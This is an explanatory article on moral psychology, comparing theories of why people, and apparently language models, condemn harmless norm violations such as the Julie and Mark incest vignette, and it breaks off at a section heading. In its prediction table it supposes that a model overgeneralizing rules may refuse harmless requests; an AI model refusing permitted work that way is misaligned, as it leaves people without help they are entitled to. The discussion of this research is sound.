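# Why people and language models condemn harmless rule-breaking

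## The question and the cases it is tested on

In moral psychology, a harmless violation is an act that breaks a norm but hurts nobody in the story that describes it. Many people still call such acts wrong. Psychologists have argued about why since the late 1980s, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce verdicts on these stories, which researchers can compare with people's.

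Most of the argument rests on a few short stories. The best known comes from Björklund, Haidt and Murphy's *Moral dumbfounding* (2000). Julie and Mark, a sister and brother on summer vacation from college, are travelling in France and spend a night alone in a beach cabin. They agree to have sex, expecting it to be interesting and enjoyable, and at least a new experience for both of them. Julie already takes birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer. The reader is then asked whether it was OK for them to have sex.

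In one story from Haidt, Koller and Dias's *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), a car kills a family's dog in front of their house. The family has heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cut up the body, cook it and eat it for dinner. Another story describes a plain breach of etiquette, in which a man always eats with his hands, after washing them, whether he is alone or in company.

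All three acts break a norm that most readers will recognize, and none has a victim in the text, but the norms are of different kinds. Sex between siblings breaks a taboo, a prohibition so strong that people rarely discuss the act. Eating the dog is a purity violation, which people condemn as degrading, unnatural or contaminating. Eating with one's hands breaks a conventional norm, a rule that people think depends on local custom or on somebody's authority, and much of the world has no such rule. The classes overlap (incest disgusts people too), but people feel differently enough about them that an explanation of why they condemn incest may not explain much about why they condemn bad table manners.

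Haidt and colleagues wrote four more stories about acts meant to offend without harming anyone. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but doesn't because he is very busy. A brother and sister find a hiding place and kiss passionately on the mouth. A man buys a dead chicken at the supermarket each week, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it. The researchers used the chicken story only with adults, and the Philadelphia Board of Education would not let them read the kissing story to public school children. Among adults, 72% said that seeing the dog eaten would bother them and 79% said the same about the chicken story, compared with 40% for the flag and 37% for the broken promise.

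*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) uses a version of the standard cannibalism case in which Jennifer, a research assistant in a pathology lab, is a vegetarian because she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. One night she sees a donated body that the lab is about to cremate, thinks it irrational to waste edible meat, and takes a piece home to cook. The person died of a heart attack and she cooks the flesh thoroughly, so there is no risk of disease.

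### A rule whose reason has lapsed

A driver comes to a red light at four in the morning on a straight road, with a clear view and nobody in sight. The rule about red lights exists to keep drivers from hitting one another or pedestrians. It is a harm-based norm, meaning a rule whose purpose is to prevent harm to someone, and on this road there is nobody to hit. Suppose a passenger says it would still be wrong to drive through, and the passenger's only reason is that red means stop. The passenger has overgeneralized by applying a rule to a case where the reason for the rule does not hold. When a trained model does this, researchers call it misgeneralization.

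Overgeneralizing isn't always foolish. Drivers who decide for themselves when a road is empty will sometimes be wrong, and a habit of always stopping may save more lives than good judgment does. Passengers who object also aren't always overgeneralizing. One may suspect that a cyclist without lights is around the bend, and another may think that citizens should obey traffic law whatever the consequences. They all object in the same words, so we can't tell from the verdict alone who is overgeneralizing.

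The idea also requires a norm based on harm. The norm against incest is an obvious candidate, since sex within families can produce sick children and wreck the family. The story of Julie and Mark is designed to remove those dangers one at a time. In the dog case, it is less clear what harm the rule was meant to prevent.

### What "nobody was hurt" leaves open

It is harder than it looks to tell whether the reason for a rule no longer applies in a story. Whether harm occurred, whether it was likely, and what the person or model judging the story believes about each are separate questions.

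Stanley and colleagues distinguish the first two with the case of a drunk driver who gets home safely. People know that no harm occurred, yet they condemn the drive because of what it risked. Julie and Mark are in a similar position. The contraception makes a pregnancy unlikely, but nothing in the text suggests the siblings could be sure beforehand that their relationship would be undamaged. Greene (2017) reports in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that the philosopher Peter Railton describes them as playing Russian roulette with their relationship.

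Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that many readers will doubt the story's happy ending, even though it is stipulated, because they find it hard to set aside what they know about the real world. In their own interviews, the experimenter listed the siblings' precautions and said it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. That is a fair reply to someone who says the sex will harm the siblings, but it doesn't answer someone who says it could have harmed them. Royzman and colleagues list these as separate reasons.

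The 1993 stories had the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Haidt and colleagues asked adults whether anyone was hurt, 36% said the kissing siblings might harm themselves, and 23% named someone else, mostly the parents if they found out. In the other four stories most adults saw no harm, but a few named victims the researchers can hardly have intended, such as the dead mother's spirit or the flag. Some readers may therefore see harm in a story written to be harmless. The hard case for any theory based on harm is a person who accepts that no harm occurred or was likely but condemns the act anyway.

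### Moral and conventional norms

Calling an act wrong can mean several things, and people usually tell them apart using distinctions from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who dominated the field before him, held that young children treat all rules as commands from adults. Turiel thought that children distinguish two kinds of rules from an early age. On his account, a moral norm concerns harm, justice or rights, and it applies to people everywhere, whatever anyone in charge says. A conventional norm keeps a particular group running smoothly, and the group or its leaders can change it.

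To test this, an experimenter describes a transgression, such as a girl pushing a boy off a swing or a pupil coming to school without the required uniform, and then asks about it. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, set out the questions:

- Seriousness: is the act wrong, and how wrong?
- Authority: would it still be wrong if the teacher said that there was no rule against it?
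- Generality: is it wrong in other places and at other times as well?
- Justification: why is it wrong?

Children typically say that hitting and stealing are serious, that no authority could make them right and that they are wrong elsewhere too, and they mention the victim. They say that breaking rules about uniforms and forms of address is less serious and that another school could have different rules. *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments* (Turiel and Banas, 2020) quotes a five-year-old boy who rejected hitting even if the school allowed it, because it hurts people and makes them unhappy. Most children draw this distinction by age four, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, and researchers have found it in many countries.

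Harmless violations test Turiel's theory because it ties the moral pattern of answers to harm, justice and rights. Haidt (1992), in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*, pointed out that, on this theory, anyone who sees no victim should class the act as a matter of convention or personal choice. But in a 1991 study by Turiel and two colleagues, many American students gave the moral pattern of answers about incest, judging it wrong in every country and whatever the law. They typically defended the judgment, however, by appeal to custom or to the natural or religious order. A rule of etiquette can produce a similar result if breaking it is disgusting enough. The philosopher Shaun Nichols told people about a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. American children judged such acts serious, wrong even with the host's permission, and wrong elsewhere. College students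 agreed, except that they did not judge the acts wrong elsewhere.

Harmful acts can also break the pattern. Kelly and colleagues asked 1,635 adults online about harms unlike those in a schoolyard, including an officer whipping a drunken sailor, either today or three hundred years ago, and did not get the full set of moral answers. It is therefore safer to interpret each answer separately than to combine them into a single verdict of "moral".

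Studies also differ in the questions they use. Haidt and colleagues left out the question about authority and asked instead whether someone should stop or punish the actor. Turiel's school does not accept punishment as a sign that a judgment is moral, because people also punish breaches of convention, so part of the disagreement between the two camps may come from the choice of questions. All of these questions are meant to 

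distinguish moral judgments from other kinds of judgment, and none tests whether a judgment is correct.

### Four explanations

According to the overgeneralization view, people learn rules against acts that usually do harm, and they still apply the rule, or have the feeling that goes with it, when the harm is absent. In Greene's version, intuitions trained on ordinary cases misfire when a story removes the usual link between an act and its consequences.

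On the perceived-harm view, people condemn the act because they think it hurts or might hurt someone, even when the story describes it as harmless. Royzman and colleagues emphasize that people don't believe the harmless outcome, while Stanley and colleagues emphasize the risk of harm.

According to the purity view, people can object to degradation or contamination in itself, without thinking about injury. Haidt and colleagues connect this view with anthropologist Richard Shweder's "ethics of divinity", a moral code about keeping body and soul pure that some cultures develop much further than others.

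On the norm-enforcement view, people want others to follow the group's shared norms, and a breach is enough to make them condemn someone. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) outlines a model of this kind by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which people who have acquired a norm are motivated both to follow it and to punish those who break it.

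Purity and norm enforcement are motives for condemnation that do not derive from concern about harm. The other two explanations start from harm, either in the rule's history or as the judge perceives it.

A language model is a useful further test because its judgments have a known origin. Developers first train it to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of human writing. After each error, a procedure slightly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The trained model can continue almost any text, including an argument about incest. People then rate or rank its answers, and further training makes answers like the ones they preferred more likely. Some developers also write down principles and have a model grade answers against them. A model's answers about Julie and Mark therefore derive from human writing, human ratings and written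 instructions. Researchers can give the model the same vignette, questions and scale as they give people, and use people's ratings as the baseline. The famous stories and decades of commentary on them are probably in the training text, which complicates the comparison.

The four explanations lead to different expectations when one changes the case or the judge.

| View | When the story rules harm out | When the judge's culture changes | When the judge is a language model |
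|---|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralization | Condemnation persists, even in people who believe the story | Condemnation follows the harm-based rules that people have learned | The model condemns harmless acts that resemble harmful ones, and may refuse harmless requests for the same reason |
| Perceived harm | Condemnation drops in those who believe the story and persists in those who doubt it | Condemnation varies with beliefs about what hurts whom | Ratings of wrongness rise and fall with the model's ratings of harm |
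| Purity | Condemnation persists where the act seems degrading or disgusting | Condemnation is strong where people learn to care about purity, even if they see no harm | The model condemns degrading acts as far as its training text and raters do, whatever its ratings of harm |
| Norm enforcement | Condemnation persists as long as the norm is in force | Each group condemns breaches of its own norms, arbitrary ones included | The model condemns whatever its training marked as forbidden, and may change its verdict when the prompt describes a group with other norms |

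Three of the four views predict that people will still condemn an act when the story rules out harm, and the perceived-harm view predicts the same for anyone who does not believe the story. So the finding that people condemn Julie and Mark does not favour any of the four. An experimenter also has to measure whether people believe the story. Haidt and colleagues partly did this by repeating their analysis using only the answers in which the person had called the act both harmless and offensive. However, they asked whether anyone was hurt, which leaves out risk.

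Differences between cultures are hard to interpret for a related reason, since two groups that disagree about eating dogs may also disagree about whether it makes people ill. Models' verdicts are hard to interpret because a model trained on the writing of people who condemn harmless acts can imitate their verdicts without anything like disgust or a wish to punish. Close agreement with human raters is therefore expected under all four views. If a model condemned acts that neither its raters nor its written principles objected to, that would be better evidence that training had made it apply a rule too broadly.

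## The view that a harm-based rule is applied beyond its reason

Some schoolchildren learn that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height without understanding why. The psychologist Max Wertheimer noted that such pupils applied the formula to shapes that looked roughly similar, where it gives the wrong answer, and failed to apply it to a long parallelogram turned on its side. Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, argues that people learn many of their moral rules in the same way. They know what a rule requires but have forgotten its purpose or never knew it.

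On Baron's account, a moral rule often starts as a parent's remark. A boy twists his little brother's arm and his mother tells him not to hurt people. She words the rule broadly because a rule about arms would be of little use, and she hasn't worked out the exceptions. The boy accepts it because people readily adopt what others teach them, a disposition Herbert Simon called docility. Because docility doesn't depend on whether the rule is good, Baron expects people to be as loyal to arbitrary rules as to well-founded ones. He observes that some people seem as attached to local customs of dress as to moral rules that look universal.

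People can narrow a rule later, but only if somebody asks what it is for and thinks of cases in which it fails. Baron thinks this happens less often with morality than with geometry, because people learn moral rules in interactions that matter to them and become committed to the rules. Some keep a rule even when they hear a good argument against it.

Most of Baron's evidence concerns rules that lead people to choose the more harmful option. In one experiment, he and Ilana Ritov asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children. They asked for the highest vaccine death rate at which people would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10. Most people set a limit well below 9, and those who showed this reluctance accepted about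 5 on average. Baron's explanation is that harmful acts are usually more deliberate than harmful omissions, so people learn to treat acts as worse, even when neither choice involves a wish to harm. The reluctance largely disappeared when he gave people a Golden Rule argument, which asks what they would want others to do for them.

Baron's work with Ritov on penalties comes closer to a harmless violation, because the story removes one purpose of the rule, deterrence. People were asked to set a penalty for a drug company whose product had injured someone without any clear negligence. The penalty would be secret, and the company was insured and going out of business, so the amount could not affect anyone's future behaviour. People still set penalties. Baron suggests that they were applying a rule about deterrence where there was nothing left to deter. But someone who thinks that companies owe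 a debt for the injuries they cause would also set a penalty, without applying any rule beyond its reason.

The same difficulty arises with taboos. Showing that people have overgeneralized a rule requires evidence of what the rule was for, and one's own moral theory is not enough. Baron judges rules by consequentialism, the view that the best decision is the one with the best expected consequences, and many people who condemn harmless acts would reject that standard. He also says that his account of how the rules develop still needs direct evidence. Some published replies addressed his practical proposals instead. Stanovich (1994), in *Decentered thought and consequentialist decision making*, responded to Baron's suggestion that schools teach people to reason from consequences. He complained that recent trends in education had downplayed and disparaged decentred thought, the ability to step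 back from one's own point of view.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied a similar idea to taboos in 2005. He called such rules moral heuristics, by analogy with the shortcuts people use to estimate probabilities. He argued that they work well in ordinary cases but go wrong when people treat them as universal principles. Incest was one of his examples. He thought the best reasons for the taboo were coercion, psychological damage and the risk to children, and that one can easily imagine cases where none of these applies. He didn't conclude that families should decide case by case, because a flat ban is easier to apply and nobody would want relatives debating whether theirs was the exception. He also allowed that the revulsion might come from natural selection, in which case people need not have learned the rule from its consequences.

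Barbara Fried, another legal scholar, asked how anyone could tell a heuristic from a principle that people hold for its own sake. Everyone agrees that the goal of guessing how common a word is is to get the right number, but the goal of a ban on sex between siblings is part of what people disagree about. She proposed counting an intuition as a principle if people still hold it as an end in itself after hard scrutiny. Haidt, replying to the same article, reported that he had interviewed several hundred people about taboo acts and that none had told him they now understood no child could result and so had been mistaken. But David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann reported that when they asked people for their most rational judgment, liberals reduced their blame for eating a dead pet, while conservatives gave much the same answer as before. By Fried's test, the same verdict could therefore be a heuristic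 for one person and a principle for another.

Ulrike Hahn and two colleagues made the more basic objection that every general rule eventually handles some case badly, so finding such a case reveals little about the mind of the person applying the rule. They wanted evidence about the process that produces the verdict. Research on learning offers several candidates for that process.

### Learning the value of an act

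Cushman (2013) draws on reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and computer programs learn from reward and punishment. Researchers distinguish two methods. A model-based learner learns what leads to what and chooses an act by working out its likely results. A model-free learner stores a number for each kind of act and adjusts it after each outcome. This number, called a cached value, is quick to look up, but it reflects only whether the act has tended to go well or badly, "without representing what makes it so".

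A small calculation shows why a cached value can persist when the harm is absent. Let a harmful outcome count as −1 and a harmless one as 0, and let the value of the act start at 0. After each outcome the learner makes this adjustment:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first harmful outcome moves the value to −0.2, the second to −0.36, and the tenth to about −0.89. If the next instance is harmless, the prediction error is 0.89, and a fifth of that is 0.18, so the value rises only to about −0.71. It would take ten harmless instances in a row to bring it within 0.1 of zero.

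Someone who reads about Julie and Mark has encountered at most one harmless case of incest. Through model-based reasoning, the reader can accept that nothing bad happened, while the cached value of incest remains strongly negative. This would explain why someone can accept every fact in the story and still feel that the siblings did wrong.

Cushman's most direct evidence comes from an experiment he and three colleagues published in 2012. They had one group of people perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun at someone or banging a toy baby on a table. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third made similar movements that didn't imitate any harm. The researchers measured the narrowing of blood vessels in the outer parts of the body, which accompanies aversion. The people who performed the pretend violence reacted more strongly than either other group,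 and those who watched reacted no more than those who made the neutral movements.

The participants in this experiment almost certainly believed the act was harmless. As Cushman points out, they would presumably not have pulled the trigger otherwise. He also argues that if the reaction came from imagining a real injury, the people watching should have had it too. This argument is weaker, because holding the gun may make an injury easier to picture, and the people performing the act may have worried about how they looked. We also can't tell from the experiment where the aversion came from, though few people have learned from experience what happens when someone hits a baby against a table.

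An aversion to doing something oneself is also different from condemning others for it, but later studies by Cushman and two other colleagues connect the two. The researchers asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, a violent act that injures no one, and about seeing a football player break a leg, an injury that involves no violent act of their own. People who were more upset by acts like the stabbing were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when the two sets of questions were asked two years apart. Discomfort at injuries like the broken leg predicted these judgments weakly or not at all.

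Cushman extends the account to sex between siblings. He reasons that since people often still condemn it after accepting that it does no harm, they are presumably responding to the act itself. This follows only if people really accept that the act is harmless, and Royzman and colleagues doubt that they do. A person might also object to the act itself because it seems degrading, and not because of any history of harmful outcomes.

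Ayars (2016) raises three further problems in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*. First, people learn from bad outcomes to avoid many acts they don't consider immoral. Someone who has been sick after eating oysters may be repelled by the thought of them without thinking that other diners do wrong, so a moral judgment must require more than a negative value. Second, one of the theory's central predictions is that people with different experiences of reward and punishment make different moral judgments, but there is little evidence that they do. Third, people judge intended harm differently from accidental harm, and Ayars finds little support for the assumptions the theory needs to explain this.

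### Inferring how far a rule extends

Cached values explain a feeling about an act. Researchers have also studied how people infer the scope of a rule from examples of its violation. Suppose a kind of act has 100 possible instances, 95 of which harm someone. A learner considers two possible rules. Under the narrower rule, the act is wrong only when it is harmful, which covers 95 instances. Under the broader rule, it is always wrong, which covers all 100. The learner then hears about five violations, all of them harmful. Both rules are consistent with these examples, but the narrower rule fits them slightly better because under it every violation is harmful.

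Suppose that each example is drawn at random from the acts that the rule forbids. If the rule is the narrow one, which forbids only the 95 harmful acts, any particular harmful act has a 1 in 95 chance of being the example. If the rule is the broad one, which forbids all 100 acts, the chance is 1 in 100. Each harmful example therefore favours the narrow rule by 100/95, and five independent ones favour it by (100/95)^5, or about 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence. If only 50 of the 100 acts are harmful, each harmful example favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1, and five favour it by 32 to 1, because five random examples of the broad rule would all be harmful only 1 time in 32.

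| Harmful instances out of 100 | Odds for "wrong only when harmful" after five examples | After ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 80 | 3.1 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 50 | 32 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

The learner's conclusion also depends on which rule seemed likelier beforehand. Suppose the learner starts by favouring "always wrong" by 2 to 1 because it is simpler, and then sees five examples, all harmful. If 95% of instances are harmful, the odds still favour the broad rule, by about 1.5 to 1. If only 50% are harmful, the odds favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1. So learners are most likely to extend a rule to harmless cases when those cases are rare. This agrees with how people treat some familiar acts, such as cutting someone with a knife. It is usually a serious wrong, but everyone knows that surgeons do it, and hardly anyone grows up believing that it is always wrong.

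The calculation depends heavily on how the examples are assumed to be chosen. If they come from all acts of that kind, and somebody then tells the learner which ones are wrong, a harmful act is equally likely to be labeled "wrong" under both rules. Such examples don't help the learner judge the harmless cases, however many there are. The same is true if a teacher deliberately picks the worst cases to make a point, as parents often do, and the learner realizes it.

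What people learn also depends on which cases come to light. Julie and Mark keep their incest secret, and others whose incest did no harm would have good reason to do the same. A learner who hears only about harmful cases will store a very negative value for the act. But if that learner believes that many such acts are harmless, and mistakes the harmful cases for a random sample of violations, the calculation favours the narrow rule. The two mechanisms can therefore have opposite effects on the same person's judgment, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

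In 2016, Shaun Nichols and four colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to moral rules to explain why people distinguish causing a bad outcome from allowing it. If learners hear only about violations in which somebody caused the outcome, a rule that forbids only causing it fits the examples better than a rule that also forbids allowing it. In their experiments, however, adults inferred the narrower rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols proposed in 2017 that people base their expectations about a new rule on the rules they already know. They taught some participants three rules against causing an outcome and others three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome.

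These experiments tested acts and omissions, so they don't show that people extend bans to harmless acts, but the same kind of carry-over could happen there. A child who has learned a dozen household rules, none with an exception for cases where nobody gets hurt, may reasonably expect the next rule to have no such exception. On this account, a person who concludes that breaking a rule is always wrong may have reasoned sensibly from limited evidence rather than misunderstood the rule.

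### Taboos that nobody explains

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, treat moral judgment as sorting things into categories, like deciding what belongs in a suitcase. Someone who travels a lot learns through practice to tell quickly what to pack. In the same way, each time people identify an act as wrong, they get better at putting it in that category, until the verdict comes automatically. The learner needs neither a record of outcomes nor a set of rival rules. General rules emerge from this sorting. A child who has learned that hitting and kicking are wrong may group them as hurting people, and later extend the category to animals.

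When people argue about whether an act is wrong, they learn the reasons on each side. People rarely argue about taboos. When somebody mentions incest, the others typically call it wrong, perhaps express disgust, and change the subject. McHugh and colleagues give the example of the Scottish Parliament's petitions committee, which dismissed a call to legalize incest without discussing it. People therefore get plenty of practice at calling incest wrong but almost none at explaining why. This would produce moral dumbfounding, in which someone keeps a moral judgment while admitting that they have no reason for it.

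McHugh and colleagues also point out that people can have trouble explaining judgments outside morality. In one line of research, people decided whether an imaginary creature was a cat and then struggled to explain their decision. If people can be sure that something is a cat without being able to say what makes it one, then being unable to explain why incest is wrong doesn't by itself show that the judgment is unusual or that a special moral emotion lies behind it.

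A child who hears everyone call an act wrong will learn to call it wrong, whether or not it has ever hurt anybody. This helps the overgeneralization view by explaining how someone could learn a prohibition without learning its reason, and so fail to notice when the reason doesn't apply. But the support is awkward, because the same process works just as well for a prohibition that never had a reason.

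McHugh and colleagues also hold that categories shift with context. They cite a study in which people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading that someone used one when a boat sank than after reading that a basketball was worn from use. If moral categories behave this way, a story that emphasizes contraception and mutual consent should bring the absence of harm to mind and could make people condemn the act less. Their account thus allows for a taboo that practice has made rigid and for one that weakens when the story is told differently. To test the account on a harmless violation, researchers would have to say in advance which outcome they expect.

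### Incest compared with food taboos

Incest is the example that best supports the overgeneralization view. It often does serious harm, harmless cases are probably uncommon and stay hidden, and people seldom discuss why it is wrong. Apart from the complication about hidden cases, each of the mechanisms above should produce a broad prohibition that people still apply to a story like Julie and Mark's.

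Learning from experience is a problematic explanation even for the condemnation of incest. Most people have never committed incest or seen what follows from it, so whatever they have learned must come from stories and other people's reactions. Cushman also cites evidence of a different origin, from Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel's study of adults raised together in the communal children's houses of Israeli kibbutzim. The longer unrelated peers had lived together as children, the more they disliked the idea of sex with one another, and those who disliked it more also judged sex between other such peers to be more wrong. Their children would have faced none of the genetic risks of incest. If growing up together is enough to create the aversion, natural selection may have produced a crude response that usually prevents harm. That fits Sunstein's version of the view but leaves less for individual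 learning to explain.

Food taboos are harder to explain this way. The family that ate its dog did nothing to cause its death, so a rule against cruelty to animals has little to protect. A rule against eating animals found dead might prevent illness, but this family knew how the dog had died and cooked the meat. A history of harm is even harder to find for pork. A Jewish or Muslim child in a mixed town sees neighbours eat it every day and come to no obvious harm. If the child were learning from those outcomes, the prohibition should fade, yet many people who grow up this way still think it would be wrong for them to eat pork.

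A defender of cached values can reply that disapproval is a bad outcome too. If a parent's anger counts as −1, ten scoldings for eating pork will give it the same value as ten injuries would. This reply preserves the mechanism but abandons the claim that the rule is about harm to a victim. The child has learned that other people punish the act, so the explanation is hard to tell apart from norm enforcement.

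Responses to the stories that Haidt and colleagues used in 1993 are also some evidence against this view. The son who breaks his promise to visit his mother's grave is close to a textbook case of a harm-based norm without its usual victim. Promises matter because people rely on them, and his mother no longer can. Eating the dog has a much less obvious connection with harm. Yet about twice as many adults said that the dog story would bother them as said so about the promise. Being bothered by something isn't the same as judging it wrong, and the stories differ in many other ways. Still, if people condemned harmless acts mainly because they stretched harm-based rules, one would expect the broken promise to bother more of them.

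Proponents of this view also need to specify how the learner classifies the act. Julie and Mark's night is both incest and protected sex between consenting adults. A person may attach a very negative value to the first and a positive value to the second. If a theorist picks the description after seeing the verdict, overgeneralization can explain condemnation and tolerance equally well.

An experiment could avoid this by teaching people about an unfamiliar kind of act on an invented island. Some would learn that 95 in 100 instances hurt somebody, and others that 50 do. The islanders would disapprove equally in both versions, and everyone would hear of the same number of violations, presented as a random selection. The experimenter would then describe an instance that hurt nobody, check that people believed it was harmless and had carried no risk, and ask whether it was wrong. The rule-inference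 account predicts more condemnation from the group told 95. The cached-value account also predicts that condemnation will fall gradually as people learn of more harmless instances.

Both accounts would be less plausible if the two groups condemned the act equally and kept condemning it after many instances that they believed were harmless. The whole view would be less plausible if people were just as ready to condemn an act only because they found it disgusting or the islanders happened to forbid it, when it had never hurt anyone on the island and didn't resemble anything they knew to be harmful.

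## The view that people perceive harm in these acts

The experiment on the invented island would work only if people believed the act hurt nobody. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think people who condemn an act seldom believe it is harmless.

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, begin with a made-up verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Nobody has a rule against gishing, yet people judge at once that the man did something immoral. Schein and Gray attribute this judgment to the sentence's structure, in which someone acts on purpose and seems to cause a vulnerable person's suffering.

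They call this pair the moral dyad, made up of an agent who acts and a patient who suffers. Harm in their sense requires an intentional agent, a vulnerable patient and damage that the agent causes, so a landslide that kills a family doesn't count. People compare an act with this template, and the better the act fits, the more immoral it seems. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face fits very well, while a one-year-old who squashes an ant hardly fits, because people don't think that toddlers plan much or that ants feel much.

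Harm is therefore a matter of degree, and Schein and Gray complain that researchers keep treating it as a yes-or-no question. In one of their own studies, people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. Judgments of immorality followed a similar gradient. Sex with a sibling is more harmful than watching a film together and far less harmful than stabbing out the sibling's eyes, so the theory predicts that people will condemn it moderately.

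Harm is also a matter of perception. Schein and Gray mention two turkey farmers, one who sees a rich mental life in the birds and another who sees only a business. The perceived victim can be a soul, a person's future self or a whole society, if the judge thinks such things can be harmed. Schein and Gray accept that a wrong without a victim is logically possible, but they expect few people who condemn an act to see it as victimless.

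Schein and Gray hold that a moral judgment needs a broken norm and a bad feeling as well as harm, but that only harm separates the immoral from the merely odd or disgusting. Their example is an adult who spits in his soup at a restaurant before eating it, which they say strikes people as disgusting but not as wrong independently of what an authority allows. The example is a poor one for them, since the people Nichols asked about a dinner guest who spits called the act wrong even if the host allowed it.

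Among the 1993 stories, the one about a brother and sister who kiss supports Schein and Gray's view better than the others, in which most adults saw no harm. For the kiss, 59% of adults named a victim, 45% called the act wrong everywhere and 64% thought it deserved punishment. Schein and Gray take the closeness of these figures as support. However, the people who named a victim need not be the ones who condemned the act, and at least 5% must have favoured punishment without naming a victim.

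### The time-pressure experiment

In 2014, Gray and Schein published *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* with Adrian Ward. The paper used five experiments to challenge Haidt's claim that people first feel that an act is wrong and then think up reasons. If Haidt is right, finding a victim takes some thought, so people with no time to think should find fewer victims.

In the first experiment, people rated how immoral various acts were and whether the acts had victims. The acts ranged from plainly harmless (taking the bus) to plainly harmful (murder), and some were offensive but had no obvious victim (rubbing feces on a Bible). The researchers gave half the participants plenty of time and told them to think carefully, and gave the other half a tight time limit and told them to answer from the gut. The hurried group perceived more harm than the group with plenty of time.

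In the second and third experiments, supposedly harmless wrongs brought the idea of harm to mind even when people weren't deliberately looking for a victim. In the fourth and fifth, such wrongs led people to perceive more suffering. Schein and Gray point out that people saw physical pain and the misery of children, which suggests that they didn't mean "harm" figuratively, as someone might when saying that a burned flag has been injured.

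The time-pressure result is strong evidence against the idea that people have to work out a victim slowly, but weaker evidence that they perceived one. Someone who has only a moment to rate an act may give it a high score for harm because they think the act is bad and the rating lets them say so. One check would be to hurry people through an unrelated question, such as whether the act cost anyone money. If those ratings rose too, the time limit would be making people express their disapproval through whatever question they were asked.

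Schein and Gray also report that people judge whether an act is harmful at least as quickly as whether it is immoral, as one would expect if they judged harm first. But "harmful" may just be an easier word than "immoral". In another of their studies, the more immoral people found impure acts, the more they associated them with harm rather than disloyalty. The acts were incest, bestiality and prostitution, and no special theory is needed to explain why people might think of victims when they read the last two.

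### Cause or justification

None of these experiments shows that perceiving harm causes people to condemn a harmless violation. The subtitle of the 2014 paper describes the opposite direction, "from sin to suffering". Schein and Gray argue that people who see a wrong and a wrongdoer but no victim tend to infer a victim, which they call dyadic completion.

DeScioli, Gilbert and Kurzban (2012), in *Indelible Victims and Persistent Punishers in Moral Cognition*, had found that people name victims for acts they already condemn. The victim may therefore be only a justification. A person who dislikes incest for some other reason might say that it will ruin the siblings' lives because that is a respectable objection, but would condemn it just as strongly without that excuse.

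Both camps accept that condemnation can lead people to see victims, but they disagree about whether seeing a victim then strengthens the condemnation. Schein and Gray think it does, and they call the result the dyadic loop. A child whose parents say only that an act is wrong comes to see it as harmful, which makes the child surer that it is wrong. If the victim is only a justification, there is no loop. The time-pressure experiment can't settle the disagreement, because justification can also be quick: someone might feel that an act is wrong and see a victim an instant later, without deliberate thought.

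To separate the two, an experimenter has to change one and see whether the other changes. The most direct method is to give people who condemn an act good evidence that it is safer than they thought, and check that they believe the evidence. The experimenter can also change how much people need a justification, by warning them that they will have to defend their verdict to a sceptic or by giving them another acceptable reason for it, such as a law.

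| What the experimenter changes | If perceived harm causes the condemnation | If the victim is a justification |
|---|---|---|
| People come to believe that the act is safer | They condemn it less | They condemn it as much as before and may name another victim |
| People expect to defend their verdict | They see about as much harm as before | They name more victims |
| People receive another acceptable reason | They see about as much harm as before | They name fewer victims |

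The test in the first row requires people to change their minds about the harm, and the interviews about Julie and Mark suggest that this is hard to achieve. Increasing perceived harm is easier. When Stanley and colleagues drew attention to harms that could have occurred, people rated taboo acts as more wrong. The causal account predicts this result, although people who are told to think about dangers may also guess what the experimenter expects.

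Jake Womick and colleagues studied people's assumptions about who is vulnerable to harm. Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026) quotes their abstract. They sort possible victims into four clusters: the environment, the powerful, the divine, and "the Othered", meaning groups that others treat as outsiders. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable and invulnerable groups, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. Changing these assumptions in an experiment changed people's moral evaluations.

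Schein and Gray's account depends on causation running in that direction. But Womick and colleagues apply their results to disputes over issues such as immigration, policing and racism, where everyone can point to a possible victim. The cluster closest to a harmless violation is the divine, since someone who thinks God can be hurt may see a victim in the story about the Bible. A more direct test would give people two versions of the Julie and Mark story that differ only in whether the siblings seem emotionally fragile or robust.

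Even if the test succeeds, a person may condemn incest partly because it seems dangerous and still exaggerate the danger to justify the judgment when asked for reasons. The experiment would therefore have to measure how much the condemnation changes, not just whether it does.

### Harm that people don't condemn

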